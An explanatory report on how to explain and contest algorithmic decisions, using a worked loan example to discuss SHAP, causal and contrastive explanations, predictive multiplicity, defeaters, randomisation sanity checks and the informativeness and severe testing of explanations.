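| Alice, credit | 0.174 | 0.240 | 0.199 |
| Bob, gender | −0.107 | 0.038 | 0.019 |
| Bob, credit | 0.343 | 0.228 | 0.119 |

Alice's gender ranks above her credit only in the last column. SHAP also gives gender an attribution of the same size for both applicants, although gender kept Alice from being considered and only got Bob to the check he failed.

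The numbers depend on a choice that the analyst should declare. Holding the record fixed in every run would give Alice about 0.316 for gender and 0.158 for credit, so the gap widens or reverses with a setting that the bank's procedure doesn't determine. It is reasonable to assign some responsibility to credit, because this bank might have checked hers. But about nine-tenths of the 0.199 comes from runs that also changed her gender, so it doesn't measure what better credit alone would have done for her.

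The average is much quicker to compute. In the researchers' benchmark, exact search ran out of time at about 17 variables, while sampling still worked with at least 73. But the average requires a causal model that can simulate what would have happened to a particular person, and Urbaniak and colleagues leave open how to establish that such a model is right. The Old Boys' Club Bank could write one from its own rulebook. If its log shows whether it checked Alice, it should use that fact instead of an average over the possibilities.

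### Credit for indirect effects

*Causal Shapley Values* brings causal assumptions into SHAP itself. When some inputs are missing, the method fills them in with the values they would tend to take if someone had set the known inputs by intervention:

v(S) = average output given do(inputs in S = the person's values)

If income affects savings at the same rate of 0.25 across all applicants, and the landline is unrelated to either, then setting income to Ana's 40 instead of the average 46 would reduce savings from 5 to 3.5. When income comes first in the order, it lowers her score by 6 points directly and by 3 through savings. Her actual savings of 4 then add back 1 point. When savings come first, they lower her score by 2 points and income lowers it by 6.

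| | Income | Savings | Landline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (interventional) SHAP | −6 | −2 | −4 | −12 |
| Causal, both orders averaged | −7.5 | −0.5 | −4 | −12 |
| Causal, income always first | −9 | +1 | −4 | −12 |

In the last row, her savings count in her favour because they are higher than expected for her income. *Causal Shapley Values* calls the version that always puts causes first "asymmetric". This version suits factors with a clear order in time, while averaging over the orders is less sensitive to mistakes in the assumed graph.

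The paper's main example is a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13°C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Ordinary SHAP explained both predictions in nearly the same way, by temperature. The causal version also attributed part of each prediction to the season, since 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. This required only the assumption that the long-term trend comes first, then the season, then the weather, and a stated way to treat inputs at the same level, rather than a full causal model.

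None of this shows whether a factor affects the real outcome. The output in the formula is the model's prediction, so Ana still loses 4 points over the landline in every row, although it has no effect on repayment. This also leaves Alice's case unsettled. With gender and credit as the only inputs, causal and ordinary SHAP values are identical, because neither input affects the other. When Urbaniak and colleagues added the failed check as a third input, the causal version still assigned 0.176 to her credit and 0.097 to her gender. It gave no answer for Bob, because the calculation required a prediction for someone with good credit who had failed the credit check.

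### How much causal knowledge an explanation needs

Karimi takes the strongest position on this. He thinks researchers disagree about explanations because they neglect the causal model of the system being explained, which is what would make an explanation correct. He divides the field into six questions, from what explains the distribution of the data to why a decision would have differed with another input. He argues that anyone with the true causal model can answer all six, and that any other model will get at least one wrong.

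The claim that every other model must fail is weaker than it sounds, because it follows almost immediately from Karimi's assumption that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of his six questions. It also applies only to answering all six correctly, and someone who wants just one answer may need far less.

The opposing view, which underlies Janzing and his co-authors' case for interventional SHAP, is that a question about the program needs no causal model of the world. *Causal Shapley Values* objects that interventional SHAP gives no credit to root causes that work through other factors, which is not how people usually assign causes. That is a good reason to want a different answer, but it doesn't make the answer about the program wrong, because the program gives Ana a score of 58 with a landline regardless of what anyone believes a landline causes.

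The two sides disagree less than it appears. Karimi's definitions allow a neural network to count as a causal model, with its layers as the variables. So for a question about the program, the program itself is the causal model, and the lender already has it. Answering Alice's question requires knowing the bank's internal steps, which its inputs and outputs don't reveal, but it doesn't require a theory of how gender and credit are related in society. Only questions about repayment, or about what will happen when Ana acts, need a causal model of the world. Karimi accepts that explanations based on correlation may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns or biases, and that the causal grounding required depends on the person's goal.

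### Evidence for each claim

| Claim | Evidence needed | The landline |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the input changes the score | Runs of the model with the other inputs held fixed | True: 48 without, 58 with |
| The factor predicts the outcome | Outcomes of past cases, preferably ones the model did not learn from | True: 90% repaid with one, 80% without |
| Changing the factor changes the outcome | A randomised experiment, or records together with a stated causal graph | False: 85% would repay either way |
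| The factor caused this decision | The steps of the procedure, and a log of which ones ran | False for Ana: the lender would still refuse her at 58 |

A stated causal graph counts as evidence only if someone can challenge it. The lender should write down which causal links it assumes, who supports them, and which factor would most distort the result if left out. In the landline example, that factor is a settled address. If the lender had left address out, it would have compared 90% with 80% and attributed the whole difference to the telephone.

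If the lender has neither an experiment nor a graph it is willing to defend, it should declare the answer "predictive only". The factor may still have an effect, but the lender doesn't have the evidence to establish one. Savings may help people repay by giving them something to fall back on, or careful people may both save and repay. The formula gives 2 points per thousand in either case. The lender can still tell Ana that savings of 10 thousand will get her the loan, because that is a claim about the score, but it shouldn't tell her that saving will make her a safer borrower.

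The same declaration should limit what the lender's own staff do with the answer. A predictor is good enough for ranking applicants as long as the conditions that produced the records continue. It isn't good enough for designing a scheme to help borrowers repay, because paying for landlines would cost money and leave the repayment rate at 85%. For Ana, the wording could be:

> A landline adds 10 points to your score. Borrowers with a landline have repaid more often, but we have no evidence that getting one makes anyone more likely to repay. We may give it less weight in future.

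## Explaining why two similar cases were treated differently

Ana and Ben earn the same, but the lender approved him and refused her, and she wants to know why. Answering her requires a matched comparison between the two of them. Ben scored 12 points higher than Ana, 10 because he has a landline and 2 because he has an extra thousand in savings. Income explains none of this gap, even though it is where Ana loses the most points when she is compared with all applicants.

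Dividing up the points does not fully answer her question, because the decision also depends on the threshold. She would score 50 with Ben's savings and no landline, and 58 with his landline and her own savings. Neither score reaches the threshold, so she needed both. "Mostly the landline" is therefore a fair account of the gap between their scores, but it does not explain well why the decisions differed.

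### A cause with no counterpart

The philosopher Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, asks what makes a cause a good answer to "Why this rather than that?" Suppose Smith contracted paresis, a disease that syphilis can cause, and Jones did not. If only Smith had syphilis, that explains the contrast. If both men had syphilis, it doesn't explain the contrast, even though it caused Smith's paresis. Lipton's *difference condition* requires the answer to cite something that caused the outcome in one case and had no counterpart in the other.

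Lipton offers this condition as an improvement on David Lewis's, which requires a cause of the first outcome that would not have caused the second, had the second occurred. Smith's syphilis could never have given Jones paresis, so it passes Lewis's test even when both men have syphilis. By the same reasoning, a lender could cite Ana's income to explain why she was refused and Ben was not, since her income could not have caused Ben to be refused. Lipton's condition rules out this explanation because Ben has the same income.

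The landline meets Lipton's condition. Whether savings do depends on the wording, because both applicants have savings but only Ben has at least 5 thousand. Lipton admits that his account still needs a definition of a counterpart and limits on how one may describe a cause. He also leaves open what to say when several differences act together. That matters here because a lender could satisfy the condition by citing only the landline, and Ana would wrongly conclude that a landline would have got her the loan.

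Some differences between two cases can also raise the score while others lower it. Suppose an applicant with an income of 30, savings of 10 and a landline gets a loan with 60 points. Compared with that person, Ana loses 12 points on savings and 10 on the landline but gains 10 on income. By Lipton's condition, the differences to cite are savings and the landline. An explanation that cites both doesn't show that Ana would have got the loan with savings of 10 and no landline, because her higher income makes up for the missing landline.

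Lipton thinks a question about Smith and Jones is usually a question about Smith alone. The asker wants to know what would have been different in Smith's past if he had stayed healthy. Mentioning Jones holds fixed whatever the two men share, including similarities the asker doesn't know about. Ana's mention of Ben likewise holds her income fixed at 40, and she would have held something else fixed if she had named someone else.

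### The same idea in logic

Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, turn this kind of comparison into a problem a computer could solve. The input is the facts of the first case (S), the facts of the second (S′), a statement φ that holds only of the first, and a statement ψ that holds only of the second. The output has a part θ about the first case, a part θ′ about the second and a shared part χ, which must satisfy

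S ⊨ θ ∧ χ ⊨ φ ∧ ¬ψ

S′ ⊨ θ′ ∧ χ ⊨ ¬φ ∧ ψ

where ⊨ means "guarantees", ∧ "and" and ¬ "not". In words, θ and χ are true of the first case and together guarantee its outcome, and θ′ and χ do the same for the second. Of all the outputs that qualify, the method takes the shortest, which keeps out irrelevant facts. If several are equally short, it takes the one with the longest shared part.

Their first example has three yes/no facts, p, q and r. Let φ be "exactly two are true" and ψ be "exactly one is true". In the first case p and q are true, and in the second only p is. The solution is χ = p ∧ ¬r, θ = q and θ′ = ¬q. In both cases p is true and r is false, but q is true only in the first. The shared part, χ, is needed because if we know only that q is true, one, two or three of the facts could be true.

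For Ana and Ben, χ is "income is 40", θ is "savings are under 5", and θ′ is "savings are at least 5 and there is a landline". The landline appears only on Ben's side because it isn't part of Ana's sufficient reason. The answer is correct, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the lack of a landline didn't hurt Ana. Like her sufficient reason, the answer depends on which applications are possible.

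Geibinger and colleagues define this two-case version but did not program it. They programmed versions that compare one case with an imagined alternative, or one whole class with another, and tried them on small decision trees. They also prove that the two-case problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Computer scientists generally believe such problems are harder than those in NP, so comparing two long application forms could take a very long time.

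One of the paper's examples shows that a correct formula can be put into words incorrectly. A decision tree classified an iris as versicolor rather than virginica, and the computed contrast changes only petal width. In the paper's written explanation, however, the flower would have been classified as virginica if its petals had been longer than 4.75 cm. By the paper's own formulas, exceeding that length would not have been enough to change the classification.

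*Rethinking Explanations* (Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) addresses facts about two cases that match except for the name. In its example, a company that wants AI experts hires Alice and not Bob. Both are qualified, but Alice publishes on machine learning and Bob on pure mathematics. A program that only compared the two lists of facts would report "Alice is qualified" and "Bob is qualified" as differences. To avoid this, the paper's method swaps the names and cancels the facts that then match.

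They also find that Lipton's condition, taken literally, can produce a baffling answer. For example, the missing fact that would have got Bob hired can be "mathematics is a branch of AI". This explains nothing to a reader who doesn't know that Bob publishes on mathematics. Their explanations therefore list separately what counted only for Alice, what is true and relevant only for Bob, and what Bob lacked. They also include any known facts about Bob that conflict with his being hired, as does the earlier method for comparing two individuals in *Can You Tell the Difference?* (2025).

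When several explanations are available, Mahmood and colleagues prefer the one in which Bob's route to the job most resembles Alice's. In the loan example, this would favour a landline with savings of 5 over savings of 10. That suits Ana if she is asking why Ben was treated differently, but it is less useful if she just wants a loan.

### When nobody names the other case

When a question doesn't state its foil, the alternative it asks about, listeners have to guess it. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) avoids this by using questions that state the foil. BDI agents are programs that choose actions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. In the paper's example, an agent has the goal of getting coffee. It can go to the kitchen with a staff card, to Ann's office if she is in, or to a shop if it has money. It fetches its own card. A full explanation of that step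 has six parts, including that Ann was out and that the agent ranks kitchen coffee above shop coffee. If the question is why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, it is enough to say that it had a card and that it ranks using its own above borrowing.

If the question names no foil, Winikoff's method combines the answers for every valid foil, so it omits a reason only when that reason is irrelevant to all of them. A valid foil must be a possible first step of a different option at the same point of choice, and the actual step must be a possible first step of its own option. Borrowing a card and walking to the shop are valid foils, but paying at the shop isn't, because it comes later. In this example, the combined answer contains all six parts again, so it is no shorter than the full explanation.

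Winikoff's survey, which had 104 usable responses, showed the drawback of guessing wrongly. Readers preferred the shorter, contrastive explanations in two scenarios and the full ones in two others. One of the scenarios where they preferred the full explanation was about a robot making pancakes. The contrastive explanation was based on the assumption that people wondered why the robot hadn't tossed the pancake instead of using a spatula. It therefore left out the fact that the pancake was ready to turn, and Winikoff thinks this omission may be why people liked it less.

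Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, assume that when a question leaves its foil unstated, the foil is not doing the action. "Why did you refuse me?" then means "Why didn't you approve me?", and the answer doesn't compare Ana with Ben. Combining the answers for every approved applicant would include that comparison, but also differences in income that have nothing to do with Ben. It is easier to ask Ana whom she has in mind.

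### Choosing the comparator

Suppose the lender also approved Carla and Dev, each with exactly 60 points.

| | Income | Savings | Landline | What separates Ana from this person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 40 | 5 | yes | Savings and landline |
| Carla | 40 | 10 | no | Savings |
| Dev | 52 | 4 | no | Income |

All three comparisons are accurate, but only the one with Ben involves the disputed landline rule. A lender could leave out that comparison unintentionally if its software measures similarity by the number of matching inputs, because Carla and Dev each match Ana on two inputs and Ben matches her on only one.

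Any similarity measure that counts landlines will favour people who, like Ana, have none. If the person chosen for comparison has no landline either, its absence can't appear as a difference between them. Testing a disputed factor requires a comparison with someone who differs in that factor but matches on everything else. Here, that would be an applicant with Ana's income and savings plus a landline, whom the lender would also refuse.

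If Ana names Ben, the lender should answer about Ben, even if other applicants are more similar to her. But she may be wrong about his finances, and the lender can't correct her without disclosing his private details. With his consent, it can use the real figures. Otherwise, it could give the full comparison to a regulator and show Ana an invented applicant with the same score. When the lender or an auditor chooses whom to compare her with, it should report every approved applicant within a preset distance of Ana.

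The choice of measure also causes trouble for a popular principle of fairness, that similar people should receive similar results. In symbols, a scoring system satisfies it if, for any two people,

difference between their scores ≤ L × distance between them

where L is a constant. Suppose L is 1 and the lender borrows the distance from its own formula, counting 1 for each thousand of income, 2 for each thousand of savings and 10 for a landline. Ana and Ben are then 12 apart, as are their scores, and the lender passes. It would pass with any pair of applicants, whatever weights it had chosen. If landlines have no effect on repayment, one could argue that the distance should ignore them. Ana and Ben are then only 2 apart, and the lender fails. People who disagree about whether landlines should count will therefore also disagree about whether Ana and Ben are similar.

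A yes/no decision is harder still, because applicants with 59.9 and 60 points can be almost identical, yet only one gets a loan. Developers can at least train models to treat similar cases consistently. In *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026), a stronger fairness penalty during training improved a local consistency score on two small datasets, on average over five random seeds. Such a score is meaningful only if it uses a sensible definition of which cases are similar.

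### When luck made the difference

A fixed formula always gives identical applications the same result. But a lender that retrained its model on slightly different records, or with a different random seed, might get an equally accurate formula that decides some people's cases differently. Researchers call this *predictive multiplicity*. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) points out that someone refused by one model may have grounds to question the decision's objectivity if an equally accurate model would have approved them.

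Suppose again that the lender sets the landline bonus from its repayment records, but that it recalculates the bonus many times, each time using 200 borrowers drawn at random from its 200 past borrowers, with repeats allowed. In nearly half the draws, the bonus falls below 10 and Ben loses his loan. Ana scores 48 every time, so in those draws the lender refuses them both and there is no difference in treatment to explain.

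Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, measure this with a *conflict ratio*:

conflict ratio = number of models in the minority / number of models

This measure of disagreement runs from 0, when all the models agree about a person, to 0.5, when they split evenly. Ana's is 0 and Ben's is a little under 0.5. On COMPAS, a dataset about American criminal defendants, 500 retrained models disagreed on 48% of people. A complete search of more than two million small decision trees raised that share to 52%.

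A lender that retrains its model by changing only the random seed will underestimate how often models conflict. In a test on artificial data where the outcomes of half the cases were coin tosses, 10,000 models trained on a single sample showed far too little conflict, while 200 models trained on redrawn samples showed close to the true amount.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found less disagreement. They used records of prison releases in Catalonia to build 78 similarly accurate models that predict whether someone will return to prison. Two models picked at random agreed about a given person 91% of the time. All 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people, and most of the rest had scores close to the threshold.

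Models with similar accuracy don't necessarily agree about individual people. Ten models that are each wrong about 30% of people always agree if they are all wrong about the same people. But if the errors are spread evenly, three models are wrong about each person, so 21 of the 45 pairs of models disagree and agreement falls to 53%. The Catalan models made largely the same mistakes, perhaps partly because they all had to meet the same fairness and common-sense constraints. The two studies' figures aren't strictly comparable, since one differing prediction is enough to count a person as disputed, and larger collections of models are more likely to include one. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports the same problem in medicine, where models with statistically indistinguishable performance gave different predictions for individual patients.

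Some systems can give different results for the same cases without being retrained. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) ran the same 572 CVs through several hiring models seven times each. The shortlist changed by up to 18% for the language model GPT-6.1 Sol and up to 30% for GPT-6 Luna, partly because their coarse scores produced many ties at the cut-off. A candidate who asks why a rival was shortlisted may therefore receive a plausible reason for a result that would have been different on the next run.

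In *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, Sober argues that probabilistic hypotheses are limited in what they can explain when the question is contrastive. The hiring case shows why one might expect this. If two candidates had the same chance of making the shortlist, that chance can't explain why one did and the other didn't. The employer should then say that it has no further reason to give.

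It could also change the outcome. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the 78 models assigns. Compared with a single model from their first round of training, this raised accuracy from 65% to 71% and cut the false alarm rate from 43% to 28% among people who did not return to prison. It also missed 31% of those who did return, up from 17%. They argue that doubt should favour the person facing punishment. A lender could likewise approve anyone whom at least one of its equally accurate models approves, but this argument is much weaker for loans, and the lender would bear the losses itself.

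### Exchanging the facts

The record for a matched comparison should identify both cases, with their dates and model versions, and state who chose the comparator and by what measure. It should then list what the cases share, how they differ, and which differences the lender claims were needed to produce the different outcomes. For Ana and Ben, the lender can test that claim by replacing the facts in Ana's application with Ben's, one at a time and then together.

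| Ana's application with | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 48 | Refuse |
| Ben's savings | 50 | Refuse |
| Ben's landline | 58 | Refuse |
| Both | 60 | Approve |

The two middle rows show that neither the landline alone nor savings alone would have got Ana the loan. The last row is Ben's application under Ana's name. If the lender's system refused it, the cause of the different decisions would have to be something missing from the list, such as a different branch, an officer's override or a threshold that had changed between the two dates. Ten differences give 1,024 combinations. A computer can run them all easily, but that is more than anyone will want to read, so the lender should report the smallest sets of changes that reverse the decision.

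Those runs use only the current model. To find out whether the pair were treated differently by chance, the lender should repeat the runs on models retrained with new seeds and redrawn records. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) suggests also testing slightly altered copies of a person's record, which would show whether the models give conflicting decisions for everyone similar to Ben or only for him.

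*ReasonX* can search for contrasts that hold under two models. In one of its examples, a case gets the other result under the first model if a certain input is at least 3, but the second model requires at least 4, so only the contrast with at least 4 holds under both. The lender could state in advance how many of its retrained models must separate Ana from Ben before it presents the landline and savings as the reason. If it had required nine in ten, the explanation would fail, because only a little over half of the models approve Ben.

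## Naming the evidence that would overturn the answer

The lender's explanation fails if fewer than nine in ten retrained models agree. Ana asks for conditions like this in her last question. *Invalidating evidence* is a finding, named in advance, that would show that a decision or its explanation is wrong. Either can be wrong without the other.

Suppose a bank statement shows that Ana's savings are really 11. Her score is then 62, and the refusal should be overturned. The lender's explanation, that it refused her because she scored 48, is still true, since the program computed 48 from the savings figure on file. Now suppose that her savings are 4, but a log shows that an earlier filter rejected her for living outside the lender's region, before the program had computed any score. The refusal may stand, but the lender's explanation is false.

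### Attacking the conclusion or its support

Some reasons support a conclusion without guaranteeing it, and new information can defeat them. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater, developing an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* attributes to Roderick Chisholm. In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock uses the example of an object that looks red, which is a reason to think it is red. A *rebutting defeater* is a reason to deny the conclusion, such as a reliable witness's statement that the object is white. An *undercutting defeater* removes the original reason's support for the conclusion. If red lights are shining on the object, its looking red is no longer much evidence that it is red, but it may still be red, because red things look red in red light too.

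The bank statement rebuts Ana's refusal because it is a reason to think she qualifies. Suppose instead that a clerk admits to mixing up several applicants' files that day. Ana's true savings could be 11 or 1, so the lender no longer has grounds for refusing her, but it has no grounds for approving her either. It should collect her figures again and rescore the application, whereas after seeing the bank statement it should approve her.

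Evidence can contradict an explanation or remove the reason to believe it. If an auditor recomputes how many points Ana lost for income and gets 3 instead of 6, that rebuts the lender's figure. If the auditor finds that the software prints the same figures whatever model it is given, the 6 may be right, but nobody has a reason to believe it.

### Grounds for reversing a decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should make an organisation reverse a decision by its own standards. They identify three sorts:

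- *wrong facts*, provided that correcting them changes the result;
- *facts the model has no input for*, such as the dated drafts of a student accused of cheating, or a relative's binding guarantee of Ana's loan;
- *conflicting results* from models that are equally well supported.

They prove that when equally good models give conflicting results for a person's facts, the chance that the model in use gives the wrong decision is at least that person's conflict ratio, the share of those models in the minority. Whichever decision is right, the models that gave the other one are wrong. For Ben, that chance is a little under a half. In Pollock's terms, this undercuts Ben's approval without rebutting it, because a refusal would be about as doubtful.

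Standard explanations seldom supply evidence of this quality. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve an applicant's chances. She would find that odd, and Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a clash with a correct intuition reveals an error. But most models are wrong about some applicants, and this error may concern only someone whose facts are close to hers rather than her own case.

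*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) points out that counterfactuals are also a poor way to find mistakes in the data. Ana will notice that the lender has the wrong figure for her savings if it tells her that savings of 10 instead of 4 would have got her the loan, but not if it tells her, equally truthfully, that an income of 52 instead of 40 would have.

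### What would refute each answer

For the other five questions, the lender could name these findings.

| Question | Claim | Finding that would refute it | Who can look for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which observations mattered? | Compared with all applicants, Ana lost 6 points on income, 4 on the landline and 2 on savings | The applicant files give different averages, or the live formula has different weights | An auditor with the files and the formula |
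| Which rule settled it? | The lender refused her because 48 is below 60 | A log shows that a filter or an officer decided the case | The lender, a regulator or a court |
| What change would have altered it? | Savings of 10 would have brought approval, and less would not | The live system refuses her at 10 or approves her at 9.9 | Anyone allowed to submit altered applications, including Ana |
| Cause or predictor? | Landlines predict repayment but don't affect it | In a randomised trial, borrowers given landlines repay more often | The lender, or researchers working with it |
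| Why did Ben fare better? | Ana needed both his savings and his landline | The system approves her with only one of them, or refuses her with both | A regulator, or Ana if Ben shares his figures |

Ana can check her own savings figure at home, but nearly everything in the table requires the lender's files or its system.

### Explanations of random networks

Anyone who accepts a computed explanation assumes that the method behind it works. Randomisation checks test this assumption by applying the method to a model that has learned nothing useful. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) made these checks well known by applying them to saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. One check replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer, starting at the output. Another shuffled the labels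 on the training images, trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned.

Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses the gradient at one of the network's last layers, passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the gradient back to the pixels, failed. Its maps stayed the same however much of the network was random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without any model or training data. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After several rounds of randomisation, the signs in its map were scrambled and the rank correlation with the original map had dropped to about zero, but someone judging by eye would have missed the change because the bird in the test picture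 was still visible.

A lender could make the same mistake with a loan form. Suppose its software ranks Ana's inputs by how many percent each falls below the average. The landline comes first at 100%, then savings at 20% and income at 13%. This sensible-looking ranking would be the same even if the formula ignored landlines, because it depends only on the applicants' data. SHAP values do depend on the formula. If random weights of 7, 0.5 and 3 replaced the weights of 1, 2 and 10 on income, savings and the landline, Ana's losses would be 42, 0.5 and 1.2 points.

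One failed test isn't enough to reject a method permanently. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the images, and that Guided Backpropagation also passed when each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label. One likely reason for the difference is that in a picture with a single object, the edges and the relevant pixels are in much the same place whatever the network has learned.

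Researchers still use the check. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) explains image classifiers by adding up contributions from parts of the picture. Randomising the patterns that the network had learned for each class reduced its accuracy from about 92% to 1.5%, and the explanations' rank correlation with the originals from 1 to 0. The starting value of 1 is not evidence, since any explanation correlates perfectly with itself. The fall to 0 shows that the explanations depend on what the network learned, but they could still be wrong.

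Newer methods have done less well. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each ideally standing for one concept. A second language model describes each feature in words, and a score measures how well the description predicts where the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports these scores for language models of various sizes and for copies with random weights. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that replaced every word with fresh noise each time it occurred.

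The descriptions of the random networks could still be true. The networks' features tended to respond to one or a few particular words, and even a random network reacts to the same word in a consistent way, so "This feature is active on the word *bank*" can be true of a network that has learned nothing. The score supports the description, but the claim that the network has learned something needs a separate test.

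In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged but kept parts of the autoencoder at random values, though in one version those parts could change somewhat during training. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. For making targeted edits to the model, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72 respectively. The researchers also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7 to 9% of the features.

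These comparisons need not take much computation. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a test against B randomised networks can return a p-value as low as 1/(B + 1), so 20 networks are enough to get below the usual 0.05 threshold. The choice of what to randomise matters more. A simple classifier applied to a network with random weights could still predict better than chance whether film reviews were favourable. Comparing a trained network only with chance would therefore credit training with predictive ability that was there before it.

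If a saliency map fails a randomisation check, it is no evidence that the highlighted pixels mattered to the decision, though they may still have mattered.

### Faithful explanations that say nothing

If Ana asks why she scored 48 and the lender replies that its model gave her application 48, the reply is perfectly faithful but she learns nothing from it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) use a "tautological" explanation like this one in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* to show that faithfulness is not enough. Their theory concerns what a person can rule out about the model after hearing an explanation.

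Let F be the set of models that, for all she knows, the lender might be using. Let f be the actual model, x₀ her case and E(f, x₀) the explanation. Her score narrows F to

F_predict = all g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

and the explanation narrows it further to

F_explain = all g in F_predict with E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀)

An explanation is *informative* if, with positive probability, F_predict allows a set of results on a random sample of other cases that F_explain does not. It is uninformative if no list of the model's results for randomly chosen applicants, however long, could contradict it. The tautology is uninformative because it leaves F_predict unchanged. Günther and colleagues prefer this definition to their earlier one, about fitting random labels, because it is easier to interpret and makes their negative results stronger.

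As with counterfactuals, how much Ana learns depends on what she already knows. If she knows that the lender adds up weighted inputs and a constant, hearing the weights 1, 2 and 10 gives her the whole formula, because the constant must be 48 − 40 − 8 = 0. If she already knew the weights, hearing them would tell her nothing. In a model whose inputs can all vary smoothly, the slopes at her exact position are also uninformative if the score may wiggle slightly around such a formula, because even tiny wiggles can make the slopes at a single point almost anything.

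The theorems give similar results for the main methods.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function with limited slopes that change at a limited rate |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
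| Anchor without exceptions | | a tree of any depth |
| Counterfactual, perhaps not the nearest | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual, guaranteed the nearest | | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

An anchor without exceptions fixes the decision for a whole region, and so does a counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest. If the lender guarantees that savings of 10 is Ana's nearest approval under a stated distance measure, it must refuse every application closer to hers, and a single approval among them would refute the guarantee. Most programs that search for counterfactuals don't offer that guarantee. Collecting more explanations doesn't make up for its absence, because the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations. A deep enough tree can satisfy each one in a tiny region and give any decision elsewhere.

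The standard is strict because it counts only what a person can exclude with certainty, although few real models behave as erratically as the proofs allow. It is also lenient, because an explanation passes if it rules out some behaviour in a minute region, so an informative explanation may still be useless. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can help with debugging, and they leave conclusions that are only very probable to future work. A lender that uses a decision tree could at least state the tree's depth, which takes no effort and makes its SHAP values informative in this sense.

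### Tests that could have failed

Suppose the lender claims that landlines don't affect its decisions, and tries to prove it by adding a landline to Ana's application, which the program still refuses. The program would also refuse her if a landline were worth 11 points, so the refusal is weak evidence for the claim. Removing Ben's landline is a much better test, because his score falls to 50 and he loses the loan.

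Watson wants explanations to face *severe* tests, meaning tests that are highly capable of exposing a claim's flaws. He adopts the philosopher Deborah Mayo's principle that passing a test is evidence for a claim only if the test was severe. Two error rates measure severity, and both should be small: α is the probability that the test rejects a true explanation, and β is the probability that it fails to reject a false one. The landline test reruns a fixed formula, so it never rejects a true explanation and α is 0. If having a landline would reverse the refusal for one in ten of the refused applicants who lack one, testing one of them chosen at random gives a β of 0.9. Testing 22 applicants chosen at random lowers β to 0.9²², or about 0.1.

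Watson complains that the makers of the most popular explanation software largely ignore error rates. Users of LIME and SHAP also don't learn how far from the person's case the explanation holds. He reproduces an example from Wachter and colleagues in which straight-line approximations to one curve, all centred on the same point, slope up, slope down or lie flat depending on how much of the curve they cover. Watson gives anchors some credit because their stated precision can be tested.

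Many practitioners don't test their explanations severely, or at all. Of the 34 whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 23.5% either hadn't evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it, and 44.1% reported comparing explanations with expert knowledge. Experts expect income to matter in lending, so an explanation that names income will satisfy them whether or not the model uses it.

### Who should name the findings

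A lender that has to name the evidence that would overturn its explanation can choose findings that will never turn up. It might write that the explanation fails "if the applicant's score is not 48" when it already knows the score is 48. Freiesleben and colleagues note that organisations often have little incentive to give people evidence against their decisions.

Error rates help to expose a test that can't count against the explanation. If a filter had refused Ana, her score would still be 48, so the lender's test would never detect that the explanation was false. But someone has to think of the filter before they can work out that error rate. Watson admits that severe tests can't by themselves stop people from discriminating, though they make discrimination harder to hide.

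Outsiders should therefore name some of the findings that would overturn the answer. Ana knows her savings, a former employee may know about the filter, and a regulator has seen what went wrong at other lenders. They also need a way to check for those findings. Freiesleben and colleagues would let people run the model on a limited set of inputs they choose, and Huang and Grote propose much the same. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, would make such testing a legal right that people could exercise without seeing the model's internals.

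Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, of which 120 had been resolved. People who had obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and those who had obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart says this doesn't show that access to evidence causes success, since stronger cases may be more likely to get it. "Access" also partly measures how good a case already was, because in borderline cases plaintiffs counted as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. All six cases against online platforms failed despite full access, because the law shielded the platforms from liability.

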